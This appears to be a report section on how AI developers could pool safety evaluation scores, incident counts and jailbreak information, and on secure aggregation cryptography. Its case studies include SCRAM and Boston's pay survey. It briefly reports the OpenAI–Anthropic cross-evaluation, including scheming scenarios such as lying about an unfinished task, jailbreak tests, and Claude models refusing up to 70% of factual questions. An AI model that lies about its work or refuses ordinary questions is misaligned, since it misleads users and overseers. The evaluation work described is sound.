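Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The average pass rates were 46% for one model and 23% for the other, so disagreements that large could easily hide a real difference between two developers. After a later joint test of data leaks by agents, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) also noted that human and automated graders can differ over a task's context.

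In a separate part of the third round, Britain, the EU and Australia tested two models on hacking problems. They started with the same settings, and then each varied some of them. Several settings mattered less than expected. Changing the instructions or doubling the text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. The institutes used a hierarchical model, a relative of the random-effects model, to separate these influences, and found that the choice of problem set had the largest effect. Members of a pool may therefore not have to match every setting, but they need to test which ones they can safely ignore, and the answer may change with more capable models.

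### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. In each set of tests, a single team chose the questions and the grader for both companies' models, which avoids one weakness of pooling self-reported scores. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

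OpenAI still warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. It knew its own models far better than Anthropic's. One test reused prompts that people had found by probing particular OpenAI models for weaknesses. Claude did well on it, as one would expect when the prompts target another model's weaknesses. OpenAI had also developed nearly all of its 13 scheming scenarios (such as lying about an unfinished task) against its own smaller models. It left out some tests because Claude had no equivalent of the "developer message", a separate channel for instructions in OpenAI's models.

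On a jailbreak test, the Claude models scored a little below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from its automatic grader, which often marked a polite change of subject as compliance. The grader made this error with every model but more often with the Claude models, so adding more trials would not average it out.

Refusals were a problem here as well. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's models answered far more often, and gave more correct and more false answers. On one of the two tests, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models, so which company looks better depends mostly on how one counts a refusal. OpenAI also says the questions become almost trivial with web access.

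The exchange gave both companies examples of failures they might have missed, which was its purpose. Adding the scores together would have mixed differences between the models with differences in how well the tests fitted them.

### Toward a common format

One response is to record the test conditions with every score. In its 2026 guidance, the network asks evaluators to keep full logs and to note the model version, the company running the model, the exact test code, the prompts and the scoring settings. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, had earlier released draft practices for automated tests, which it says are reflected in the network's preliminary consensus. But the network's document mainly covers capability tests. It excludes jailbreak and refusal tests, tests of how models tend to behave, and most problems specific to testing agents, so it leaves out much of what organizations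 would want to pool for safety.

Other projects aim to standardize how results are reported. STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in August 2025, lists what developers should disclose about their tests for chemical and biological risks. Every Eval Ever, which a coalition of evaluation researchers launched in February 2026, is a common file format for results from different testing software.

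Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is the broadest guidance. It recommends that evaluators report a test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. For example, if a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may not be better. The guidance also advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material and part of the test set, and to share jailbreak methods only with trusted parties such as the developer or a government institute.

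Good records help because people lose track of details. In the institutes' hacking tests, one of the two anonymous models did worse when the testers made its output more random. The full report identifies it as Model E, but the British summary identifies it as Model F.

In a confidential pool, though, a record of the model's version usually reveals who made it, and a record of an unusual setting may do the same. An operator that sees everything can use these details to decide which scores can be combined. Members that want to hide their scores from the operator can't attach these details, so they have to agree on the test conditions in advance.

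### Counting incidents

Incident counts have all these problems and usually also lack a denominator. Members disagree about how to count near misses and repeated failures, and they may count the same event more than once. If a hospital's diagnostic system fails, the hospital, the software company and the developer of the underlying model could each report it. Anyone who reads the reports can spot the duplicates, but if the three counts are hidden and only added together, the total will include the same failure three times.

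Members that report incident rates must also use the same denominator. For example, two developers might each report five incidents, the first over a million ten-minute agent tasks and the second over 100,000 ten-hour tasks. The second developer's rate is ten times higher per task, but the first developer's is six times higher per hour of work. Hours may be the better measure if the danger grows with the time an agent runs unsupervised, but tasks may be better if most failures come from misreading the request at the start.

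The OECD's common reporting framework, from February 2025, has 29 criteria for describing an event, seven of them mandatory. The criteria include what happened, how severe the harm was, whom it affected and what kind of system was involved. The OECD also has a separate term, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm, so a pool that adopts its vocabulary can count near misses separately. Using the framework would make reports from different countries easier to sort and compare. But each report describes one event, so even a complete set doesn't show how often the systems ran without trouble or how hard anyone looked for failures.

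### What members can pool now

Warnings are the easiest to pool, because a written account is useful without a denominator. A shared jailbreak can also produce comparable scores later if every developer tries it on its own models in the same way. Members can add up counts of rare and obvious events, such as thefts of model weights or deaths, once they agree on a definition and somebody removes the duplicates, though the totals would not be rates.

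Test scores can be combined if members use the same questions, grader, number of attempts and rule for refusals, and if the models' versions and safeguards are comparable. The scores developers already have from their own tests rarely meet these conditions, and a different way of averaging them won't fix that. Rates of incidents and near misses are harder to combine, because members would need shared definitions, a common measure of use and similar efforts at detection.

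Members of a pool that hides individual results have to settle all this before it starts, because nobody can pick out Lab B's ten-attempt score once it is in the total. As a precaution, every member could first run the agreed test on the same freely available model and compare the results openly. If their scores differ by more than chance can explain, they aren't yet running the same test.

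## How can a total be computed without anyone seeing the parts?

Once a pool's members agree on what to count, they can add up their counts without showing them to one another or to an operator. The simplest method is additive secret sharing. Each member splits its number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives each share to a different holder. Each holder adds up the shares it receives and publishes only the sum.

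### Three labs and 15 incidents

Suppose three labs had 4, 9 and 2 incidents last year and want to know only the total. They do their arithmetic modulo 101, which means they add or subtract 101 until they get a number from 0 to 100. For example, 206 becomes 4.

Lab A picks two shares at random, 37 and 80. It then works out the third, 89, so that all three add up to 206, or 4. Labs B and C do the same with their own numbers:

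| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 37 | 80 | 89 | 4 |
| Lab B | 15 | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| Lab C | 70 | 5 | 28 | 2 |
| Published sums | 21 | 44 | 51 | 15 |

Each holder sees one column. Holder 1 adds 37, 15 and 70 to get 122, then publishes the remainder after dividing by 101, which is 21. The three published sums add up to 116, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 101, and that is the labs' total.

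If Holders 1 and 2 secretly compare their shares of Lab A's number, they learn nothing new about it. Their shares, 37 and 80, add up to 117, or 16 after subtracting 101. The missing share would be 85 if Lab A had no incidents, 89 if it had 4, and 94 if it had 9. Every count from 0 to 100 fits exactly one missing share. Lab A drew 37 and 80 at random, so that pair was equally likely whatever the count was. Any other two holders would also learn nothing by comparing shares, however much computing power they had.

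The labs themselves can hold the shares, or outsiders can, such as a university and an auditor. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which members send shares to several servers, and the data stays private as long as at least one server is honest.

The total is accurate only if every holder is honest. If Holder 2 publishes 45 instead of 44, the total becomes 16 and nobody can tell. The labs also need a modulus larger than any total they might reach, since with a modulus of 101, a true total of 115 would come out as 14.

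### Masks that cancel

A pool can also use a single operator. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a method designed for phones that help train a shared model, such as one that predicts the next word of a text message. Each pair of members agrees on a random number, called a mask. One member adds the mask to its own number, and the other subtracts the mask from its own.

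Suppose Labs A and B agree on 30, A and C on 72, and B and C on 58, and the lab that comes first in the alphabet always adds. Then the labs send the operator these numbers:

- Lab A sends 4 + 30 + 72 = 106, or 5.
- Lab B sends 9 − 30 + 58 = 37.
- Lab C sends 2 − 72 − 58 = −128, or 74.

The operator adds 5, 37 and 74 and gets 116, which is 15 modulo 101. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and only the total is left.

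In practice each pair agrees on a short secret seed and uses it to generate as many masks as it needs. Bonawitz and colleagues used Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which lets two parties derive a shared secret from messages that anyone can read. Its security relies on a mathematical problem that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Someone who recorded the messages today might therefore be able to remove the masks years later.

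Some masks don't cancel if a member drops out. Suppose Lab C's connection fails before it sends its number. The operator then has 5 + 37 = 42, which still includes the 72 and 58 that Lab C's number was supposed to cancel. Labs A and B could reveal those two masks, but if one of them also failed, the operator would again have no usable total.

So before anyone sends a number, each member splits the secret key behind its masks among all the members, using a method called Shamir secret sharing. It lets any chosen number of members recover a secret. To share the number 4 so that any two of three members can recover it, a lab draws a line that has height 4 at position 0 and a random slope, say 30. The heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 34, 64 and 94, and each member gets one of them. Two points determine the line, while a single point is compatible with every possible secret. (To require four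 members instead of two, the lab uses a random cubic curve.)

Recovering a member's masks can expose its count if its message was only late. Suppose the operator recovers Lab C's masks and Lab C's message then arrives. The operator can calculate 74 + 72 + 58 = 204, which wraps around to 2, Lab C's count. A dishonest operator could do this deliberately. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each member add a second mask of its own and share that as well. For each member, the operator may ask the others to help remove either the masks it shares with them or its own mask, and an honest member never helps with both. If Lab C's own mask is 20, it sends 94 instead of 74, and an operator that lies about Lab C dropping out gets 22 instead of the true count of 2.

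Many pools could do without much of this. *FederBoost* (2020), a method for training models across institutions, assumes that large organizations will not drop out partway through and uses a much simpler protocol. Six AI developers adding up their figures once a quarter could start again if one had a technical problem.

### Encryption that allows addition

Another approach is to encrypt the numbers so that anyone can add them without decrypting them. The three labs could use one such method, a version of ElGamal encryption, as follows. All the arithmetic is modulo a very large prime, and *g* is a public number.

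1. Each lab picks a secret key *k* and publishes *g*ᵏ. Multiplying the three published keys gives a joint key, *h*.
2. To encrypt its count *m*, a lab picks a random number *r* and publishes the pair *g*ʳ and *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ.
3. The operator multiplies the labs' pairs together. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the result is *g*ᴿ and *g*¹⁵*h*ᴿ, where *R* is the sum of the three random numbers.
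4. Each lab raises *g*ᴿ to the power of its own secret key. The product of the three answers is *h*ᴿ, and dividing by it leaves *g*¹⁵.

The labs then try small exponents until they find 15, which is quick for an incident count.

Nobody can open the result without every lab's key, so each lab has a veto. Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* describes a framework for measuring cyber risk that combines this kind of encryption with multi-party computation, so that the participants have to authorize the decryption of a result. Each lab should check what it is being asked to open, because an operator could present Lab A's pair as the total. The labs can prevent this by multiplying the published pairs themselves.

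The veto is also a weakness, because a single lost key makes the total unreadable. The last lab to answer in step 4 can also work out the total from the others' answers and then refuse to send its own. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) describes a scheme in which every participant must help create keys and decrypt results, and calls it impractical on a large scale. This objection is much less serious for six companies than for thousands of phones.

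### Who has to be honest

Cryptographers distinguish between two kinds of dishonest participant. Semi-honest participants follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see, and may share what they learn with each other. Malicious participants may also send false messages. Many methods are secure only if no participant is malicious. That is a reasonable assumption for companies that have signed a contract and would face lawsuits if caught cheating, but it could be wrong.

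For a pool of six members, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Who could expose one member's number | What happens if a member vanishes midway |
|---|---|---|
| Additive shares with three outside holders | All three holders together | The holders leave it out |
| Pairwise masks, with any four members able to recover a key | The operator and four semi-honest members, or a lying operator and two malicious ones | The total survives the loss of up to two members |
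| Shamir shares held by the members, with an honest majority | Any three members | The members start again |
| Additive encryption with six keys | All six key holders together | Nobody can open the total |

The four in the second row is a compromise between tolerating dropouts and resisting collusion. As *LightSecAgg* (2021) points out, the number of members left after dropouts must exceed the number that may collude. If the pool let any three members recover a key, it could tolerate three dropouts, but an operator would need only three accomplices to recover one.

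A lying operator needs fewer malicious members because it can tell some members that Lab C has dropped out and others that it hasn't. It needs four shares to remove the masks Lab C has in common with the others and another four to remove Lab C's own mask. Each honest member supplies only one kind of share, but a malicious member supplies both, so the operator gets at most seven shares with one malicious member among six, and the eight it needs with two.

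Bonawitz and colleagues handle this situation by adding a round in which members sign the list of those still present and check one another's signatures. Members also register their identities in advance, so that the operator can't invent participants and outvote the real ones. Registering six well-known companies is much easier than registering a million phones.

None of these methods protects a member from the other five acting together. They can simply subtract their own numbers from the total.

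### What it costs

Masking adds little computation or network traffic for a pool of organizations. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 phones, each contributing about a million numbers, masking requires 1.73 times as much traffic as sending the numbers openly. The operator's work is the bottleneck, since it grows roughly with the square of the number of participants. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* describes a later method in which each participant's work grows far more slowly as the group gets larger, but this makes little difference to six labs with a few hundred numbers each.

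In *Secure aggregation of sufficiently many private inputs*, Veugen, Spini and Muller (2025) tested a system closer to what a safety pool would need. It adds up how often organizations have seen particular signs of a cyberattack, such as a malicious file. With 20 parties, it could compute three totals a second, and the researchers estimate that 100 parties could compute 10,000 totals overnight.

More complicated calculations are also practical. *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Vulnerability Assessment using Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Cordova Niewold, 2026) used invented data to compute an average risk score, the highest score and the number of organizations above a limit. Runs with up to ten organizations took less than 0.11 seconds and 5 megabytes of traffic, and runs with 50 took about six seconds and 475 megabytes. The organizations were all simulated, and the method was secure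 only against semi-honest participants, so a real pool would be slower. But even if it took a thousand times as long, a pool of ten would finish in under two minutes.

### From a total to a member's own standing

Members can learn how much their counts vary by also adding the squares of those counts. For the three labs the squares are 16, 81 and 4, which total 101. (This total is zero modulo 101, which is another reason to choose a larger modulus.) The average square is 33.7. Subtracting 25, the square of the average count, gives a variance of about 8.7 and a standard deviation of about 2.9 incidents.

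A member needs a histogram to see how it compares with its peers, and a histogram is just a set of totals. Suppose six developers agree on four bands for their failure rates: below 0.1%, from 0.1% to 0.3%, from 0.3% to 1%, and above 1%. Each developer enters a 1 for its own band and a 0 for the others, so one with a rate of 0.2% enters 0, 1, 0, 0. They then total each band separately, using any of the methods above.

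If the totals are 2, 3, 0 and 1, the developer with a rate of 0.2% knows that two of its peers did better, two are in the same band and one did worse. The median is also in its band. The developer in the top band learns that it did worst of the six. The others learn that one developer is in that band but not which one, though in such a small pool they may be able to guess.

The developers have to choose the bands before they see the results. If they choose badly, all six rates may fall in the same band, and the developers would learn very little. Narrower bands are more informative but also make it easier to work out which rate belongs to which developer.

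Some questions require more than addition. Finding the highest score, for instance, requires comparing secret numbers. The general methods of secure multi-party computation can do this, as in Cordova Niewold's experiment, but they usually need more rounds of messages.

### Checking that a number is allowed

Because the shares look random, a holder can't tell whether an entry is valid. A developer could enter a 1 in all four bands, or −50 in one of them, and ruin the histogram. The holders need a way to check each entry without seeing it.

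A system called Prio, which Barnes and colleagues build on, does this with proofs. In the histogram, each developer's entries have to add up to 1. The holders can easily check this by each adding up their shares of the four entries and publishing the result. They learn only that the sum is 1, which is true of every honest developer.

Each entry *x* also has to be 0 or 1, which means that *x*(1 − *x*) = 0. This is harder to check, because multiplying two shared numbers requires combining shares that different holders have. In Prio, the developer provides a proof that the equation holds and splits it into shares too. The holders test the proof at a random point that the developer couldn't predict. A false proof will almost certainly fail this test, and a valid one reveals nothing else about *x*.

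A member can prove in the same way that a count lies between 0 and 127, by writing it as seven binary digits and proving that each is 0 or 1. Veugen and colleagues use a similar check, multiplying every equation by a random weight and testing whether the weighted sum is zero. If the modulus is a prime *p*, a cheat goes undetected with probability 1/*p*. This is about 1% when *p* is 101, but real systems use much larger primes.

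These checks limit the damage from a false number, but they can't show that a number is true. If Lab B reports 2 incidents instead of 9, its proof is still valid and the total falls from 15 to 8. Veugen and colleagues acknowledge that "an erroneous input cannot be prevented in any protocol". Honest reporting has to be secured by other means, such as audits or incentives.

In their system, a false number can also threaten privacy. The system publishes a total only if enough members have reported at least one sighting, so that no total comes from only one or two of them. A member that saw nothing might still want to be counted, so that the group reaches the minimum and it learns the others' total. The checks stop it from being counted if it enters 0, but it can enter a false 1 and subtract that from the published total.

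### The state of the standard

Developers don't have to build all this from scratch. Barnes and colleagues' document specifies Prio3, a modern version of Prio for sums, histograms and similar statistics, and at least two public software libraries implement it. The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), a research body that works alongside the one that sets internet standards, adopted the project in April 2022. According to the review history of the IRTF's *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026), the 22nd revision appeared on August 14, 2026, and a final poll of the steering group opened on October 18. By the end of October, three members had said they had no objection, but the IRTF had not yet published the final version.

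A second document, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), specifies how participants and servers exchange messages. This one is meant to become a full internet standard, and its latest draft came out on October 21. The working group had hoped to submit it for approval by December 2023, but it still needs revisions and is waiting for another document that it refers to.

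Both documents were written for large numbers of participants, and the second assumes exactly two servers. A small pool has to be careful about who runs the servers. Stanislav Smyshlyaev, who is guiding the first document through the IRTF, asked what happens if the only participants run the servers themselves. If all but one are dishonest, they can learn the honest one's number from the total, even though the document's privacy guarantee requires only one honest server. The change log for the next revision lists answers to his other two comments but not to this one. Using outside servers prevents two members from running both and reading everyone else's numbers, but it doesn't protect an honest member if all the others collude.

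### What addition can't do

These methods don't help with written accounts or artifacts, which somebody has to read. At most, members can count how many of them have seen a certain type of jailbreak, as long as they have already agreed on what that type includes.

The nearest alternative is private set intersection, which lets two members find which items they both have while hiding the rest. In one version, each member uses a public formula, called a hash function, to convert each of its jailbreaks into a number, then raises that number to a secret power. The members exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. Since the order of the two powers doesn't matter, identical jailbreaks end up as identical numbers. The remaining jailbreaks produce numbers that don't match, and nobody can work out what they were without the secret powers.

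Private set intersection only matches items that are exactly the same. If one developer's copy of a jailbreak has an extra comma, its hash will be completely different and the match will fail. The method works much better for standardized items, such as internet addresses, file fingerprints or the official ID numbers of software flaws. Cordova Niewold also mentions variants that find items held by at least a certain number of members. If hospitals, software companies and developers gave each incident a common reference number, they could use private set intersection to find duplicates before adding up their counts.

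The method is poorly suited to warnings, though, because a developer learns only about jailbreaks it already has, while the ones it most needs to know about stay hidden. A member can also misuse the method by submitting jailbreaks that it suspects would work on a rival's model, to find out which of them the rival already knows about.

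## What happened when companies used secure aggregation?

Companies have used secure aggregation to pool data on payrolls and cyberattack losses, which they rarely show to outsiders. The closest precedent for pooling data on AI incidents is SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), a platform that MIT researchers built to find out which security failures cost companies the most. Before SCRAM, companies could combine such figures only through a trusted third party. Many refused, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, because someone might steal the data or disclose it by accident.

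### The first six firms

De Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *SCRAM*, pooled data from six firms on 171 security measures and 49 incidents, though MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* counts seven firms and 50 incidents. The firms averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. Each reported which measures it had in place, what it had lost to attacks over two years and which defences had failed. SCRAM added up the encrypted entries, and nobody could read the totals until every firm had used its own secret key.

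Three kinds of failure each cost the group more than $1 million: not stopping malware, not blocking communication over unauthorized ports (network channels that a company means to keep closed), and not managing activity logs properly. The port losses were odd because every firm had said it blocked such communication. The blocks may have had gaps, or somebody may have answered yes without checking. The MIT team could not tell which firms to call because it could see only the totals, not the individual entries.

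The pilot was also laborious. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) describes SCRAM as a fairly simple prototype that could only count and add. Staff had to enter data by hand on computers disconnected from any network, and one firm formatted its data incorrectly.

The researchers told Help Net Security that many of the firms they approached were interested but wanted to see the results of the first computation before contributing. These firms preferred to wait even though SCRAM had removed the usual objection, that someone would see their data. This was sensible for each firm, since waiting took no effort and would show whether the results were useful and whether anything leaked. But if every firm had waited, there would have been no results to see. The six firms that went first had to collect the data, and MIT then published the main findings for everyone.

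SCRAM did attract more members later, when Baral, Reynolds and colleagues used it to pool data from 83 municipalities for *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (2024). After the pilot, Taylor Reynolds of MIT had said that 70 or 80 companies would be enough to put a dollar figure on the risk of particular defences failing. There were more municipalities than that, but they had few incidents to report. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) gives their average as 0.016 incidents a year, with an average loss of about $158,000. At that rate, all 83 together would have about 1.3 incidents a year, so a pool like this needs many years of data as well as many members.

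### Four incidents among 25 firms

In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues used SCRAM with 25 American firms that already belonged to the same unnamed information-sharing organization. Each firm rated itself on 22 security controls, such as training staff and storing backups offline, from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". It also reported incidents between January 2021 and June 2023 that had cost more than $5,000. For each incident, a firm could blame up to five failed controls, and the loss was split equally among them.

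Three of the 25 firms reported a total of four incidents, which cost $580,000 altogether. That is 0.064 incidents per firm per year, with an average loss of $145,000 per incident, so the average firm could expect to lose $9,280 a year. Each firm later received a spreadsheet in which it could privately compare its own ratings with the group's. Members of a safety pool might want a similar comparison.

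In the 2020 pilot, the rate had been about four incidents per firm per year, more than 60 times higher. Most of the difference disappears after adjusting for size. The 25 firms in the later study had combined revenues of $23 billion, less than the average firm in the pilot. Per billion dollars of revenue, the pilot's firms had only a little over twice as many incidents, and the later study's $5,000 minimum could explain some of the remaining difference.

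Four incidents are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.017 to 0.16 per firm per year, almost a tenfold range.

Because the inputs were hidden, the researchers couldn't clean the data as they normally would. The software checked each file before upload, but nobody could look through the entries for a misplaced zero or a misunderstood question. The sizes of the four losses were also uncertain. Two had occurred at the same firm, and the researchers could see only a single range for both. Two firms had lost between $50,000 and $500,000, and a third had lost between $5,000 and $50,000. Given those ranges and the total, the worst-hit firm could have lost anywhere from $265,000 to $500,000, and the researchers used $450,000. To simulate future losses, they also had to guess the proportions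 of small and large incidents, and they borrowed a 75–25 split from other sectors.

These guesses matter most in the formula that Reynolds and colleagues gave the firms for estimating their own risk. It multiplies the average loss by a factor that depends on how a firm's controls compare with the group's. The researchers didn't know how well defended the affected firms were, so they assumed that firms with weaker defences had lost more. This is plausible, but the data couldn't confirm it. To fit the formula, they assigned the $450,000 loss to a firm with defences 30% below average and a $50,000 loss to one 15% above. The formula predicts annual losses of about $49,700 for a firm 35% below average and $1,700 for one 35% above, and most of that gap comes from the assumption.

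SCRAM could have tested the assumption without exposing anyone's entries. Each firm could have multiplied its rating by its loss and encrypted the result. The total of these products, together with a few other totals, would show whether ratings and losses were correlated. The researchers say they are still developing tools for this. With losses at only three firms, the answer would have been very uncertain anyway. They admit that their method is part art, and argue that a little real data is better than none. This argument is reasonable for the average loss but weaker for the formula.

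The firms had expected much larger losses. Several suggested selection bias, and the researchers agree that firms willing to join such a study are probably among the best defended. The firms might also have missed some attacks or left some out. Any of these would produce the same low total, and nobody could check which was true.

### Boston's wage gap

Employers in Greater Boston have pooled their payroll data for about a decade. In 2014 the city asked for a way to measure pay gaps without making companies reveal what they pay, and Boston University built one. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the mayor's office, runs a survey of this data every two years. More than 200 employers have signed its pledge to help close the gaps, according to Boston University's *From Data to Policy* (2025).

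Employers submit their data by additive secret sharing with two holders, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*. Each employer disguises its pay totals with huge random numbers, then sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party, which passes on only the sum of the random numbers. Employers have to trust the university and the third party not to compare what they received. The council sees only combined data, which it can break down by gender, race, ethnicity, job category and tenure, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis*.

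In 2023, women in Greater Boston earned 21 cents less for every dollar that men earned. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the gap fell to 12 cents in 2025, and that with performance pay included it fell from 30 cents to 18. The 2025 figures cover 125,000 employees at 101 organizations, about 11% of the area's employees.

That is a large improvement for two years, and some of it could come from changes in who took part. Suppose a pool includes 50,000 men who earn an average of $100,000 and 50,000 women who earn an average of $88,000. The gap is 12 cents on the dollar. Then an investment firm joins with 8,000 men and 1,000 women, and pays them all $200,000. The men's average rises to about $113,800 and the women's to about $90,200, so the gap grows to 21 cents even though the firm pays men and women equally. If the firm skips the next survey,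 the men's average drops by 12% and the women's by only 2%, so the gap falls back to 12 cents without a change in anyone's pay.

These numbers are invented, but Boston's results look similar. Men's pay fell significantly between 2023 and 2025 while women's stayed fairly stable, and men's average performance pay fell by 40%. Neha Gondal, the sociologist who presented the results, said that the data could not explain why men's pay had fallen. Employers may have cut men's bonuses that much, but the average could also have fallen because a few employers that pay large bonuses stopped taking part. Gondal also cited a 7% rise in women's share of executive jobs as a real improvement that would narrow the gap, although a change in which employers took part could affect that figure too.

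The racial pay gap is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. It widened from 27 to 31 cents over the same period, whereas the loss of a highly paid and mostly white employer would have narrowed it. But employers joined or left voluntarily, and Boston University's account gives no separate result for those that took part in both years. The council could calculate that result by asking returning employers to submit a second set of totals for their group alone. However, subtracting those totals from the overall ones would give the totals for the newcomers, which could expose individual employers' data because there might be very few of them.

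Massachusetts passed a law in 2024 requiring employers with 100 or more employees to submit pay data, and the state chose Boston University's system to combine it. The first statewide report came out in May 2025 and described who works in which jobs. Reports on wages were still in progress that spring, according to Boston University. Employers can't legally leave when their figures look bad, so a change in the statewide pay gap should be easier to interpret than a change in Boston's, although employers could still enter the wrong figures.

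### A sugar-beet auction and a study of students

Reynolds and colleagues cite two older uses of secure multi-party computation with different aims. In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers used it to trade the right to grow sugar beet. Each farmer submitted the amounts they would buy or sell at various prices, and the system found the price at which supply matched demand. Danisco, the only company that bought the beets, could have used a farmer's bids to judge how profitable the farm was and bargain harder. The farmers' association didn't want Danisco to run the auction alone, so Danisco, the association and a group of researchers each ran one of three servers, and none could read the bids by itself.

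In 2015, Estonian researchers linked about ten million tax records with half a million education records to find out whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate on time. Privacy and tax secrecy rules prevented the agencies that held the records from simply exchanging them. The records already existed for other purposes, so nobody had to fill in a new form. People also didn't have much chance to tailor their answers to the study, and they could face penalties for false tax returns. A safety pool could similarly draw its counts automatically from the logs that developers already keep, though developers have much more control over their own logs than students have over a tax register.

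### Does the technology make firms more willing to share?

Agahari, Ofe and de Reuver (2022), in *It is not (only) about privacy*, interviewed 23 experts and practitioners, mostly from automotive and mobility businesses. The interviewers explained secure multi-party computation and asked whether it would change the interviewees' views on sharing car data through an online marketplace. No such marketplace used the technology yet, so the question was hypothetical, and most of what the interviewees knew about the technology came from the interviewers' presentation.

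Many interviewees thought they would need less trust in other firms and would be less likely to lose an advantage to competitors. But they would have to trust the technology, and some wanted to know who would operate it. They also noticed a new risk, that requesting a calculation can show how a firm analyses its data. One interviewee doubted that trust was the main problem, saying that firms "do trust each other, but they are in a competition".

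The interviewees would still share only generic, non-sensitive data. This is discouraging, because firms that share only such data have little need for secure computation. An interviewee from a mobility service provider also expected the technology to create extra work for carmakers. Agahari and colleagues conclude that firms would need the skills to clean and standardize data themselves. AI developers would also need to clean and standardize their own scores if they wanted to hide them from the operator.

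*Cutting out the trusted third party in business-to-business data exchange* (Agahari, Petronia and de Reuver, 2021) reports a more favourable result from an experiment with 106 participants who represented decision-makers in logistics. They were more willing to share sensitive data through an application based on secure computation than through a trusted third party, and they rated the application as more secure and trustworthy. They saw no difference in "relative advantage", which roughly means how useful the application was compared with other ways of sharing.

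The paper appears to be based on Petronia's (2020) master's thesis, *Multiparty Computation*, which describes the set-up in detail. One group saw a website that used secure computation, and another saw a nearly identical one that used a trusted third party. Both sites offered to compare the performance of companies' warehouses, using figures such as labour costs and revenue. Participants rated their expectations beforehand and their impressions afterwards, and Petronia compared the changes in the two groups. The thesis's summary is slightly more positive than the later paper, reporting that secure computation also seemed to improve relative advantage.

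The study's design makes the result less convincing. Only the version with secure computation included an introductory video and an animation of how the system protected the data, so participants may have preferred the technology, the fuller explanation or both. Petronia also left out any explicit mention of collusion between the servers, to avoid frightening people unnecessarily, though the other version didn't warn about its own risks either. Both websites were mock-ups, so participants could say they were willing to share without putting a company's real data at risk.

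Firms' behavior is better evidence, and it is mixed. SCRAM obtained loss data that companies had been reluctant to share, but many of the firms it approached wanted someone else to go first. In Boston, 101 organizations submitted data in 2025, about half as many as had signed the pledge.

### Trusted conveners and low stakes

Even with cryptography, members still needed a convener they trusted. The 25 firms already belonged to the same sharing organization, and the Danish farmers' own association ran one of the servers. Kim Borman, who leads the Boston council, told Boston University that employers trust it not to "point fingers at them". Somebody also had to recruit the members, write the questions and explain the results. Encryption meant members no longer had to trust the convener with their data, but they still had to believe the project was worth their time and the results wouldn't be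 used against them.

The companies' pools also computed little more than sums, counts and averages, which kept the computation easy and let members understand what they were agreeing to publish. But Magrefty later found that even SCRAM's totals could reveal sensitive information about individual firms.

Members faced few consequences for submitting unfavorable numbers. Reporting heavy losses to SCRAM didn't expose a firm to a fine, and the Boston reports don't name employers with wide pay gaps. Members therefore risked little by joining and had little reason to lie, so these cases provide almost no evidence on whether members would stay honest if more depended on the results.

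AI developers could probably find a convener, since the Frontier Model Forum already brings them together, and computing a common failure rate is no more complicated than computing an average wage. Keeping the stakes low would be harder. A high total could lead to new regulation for all the developers, and with only six of them, each could noticeably reduce the total by leaving out some of its own failures. The Danish farmers also had money at stake, but the auction held them to their bids, so a farmer who overstated what they would pay for the right to grow beets could have to pay that amount.

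## How much does a total reveal when there are only a few members?

Secure aggregation hides members' numbers during the calculation, but it doesn't limit what people can work out from the total. In a pool of two, each member can subtract its own number from the total to get the other's. In a pool of three, two members can work out the third's number the same way if they share their own numbers with each other.

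Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) explain in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* that the usual definition of security only requires that participants learn nothing beyond the result and what they can infer from it and their own inputs. In a small pool, members may be able to infer a lot about one another's inputs this way, and cryptographers don't count that as a security failure. The members therefore have to decide for themselves which results are safe to publish.

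### Subtracting from one total

Baccarini and colleagues used Boston's pay survey as their model and calculated how much an attacker can learn about one contributor from a total. This depends mainly on the number of "spectators", the contributors who are neither the target nor working with the attacker. An attacker that is also a member gains nothing by entering a carefully chosen number, because it subtracts that number from the total.

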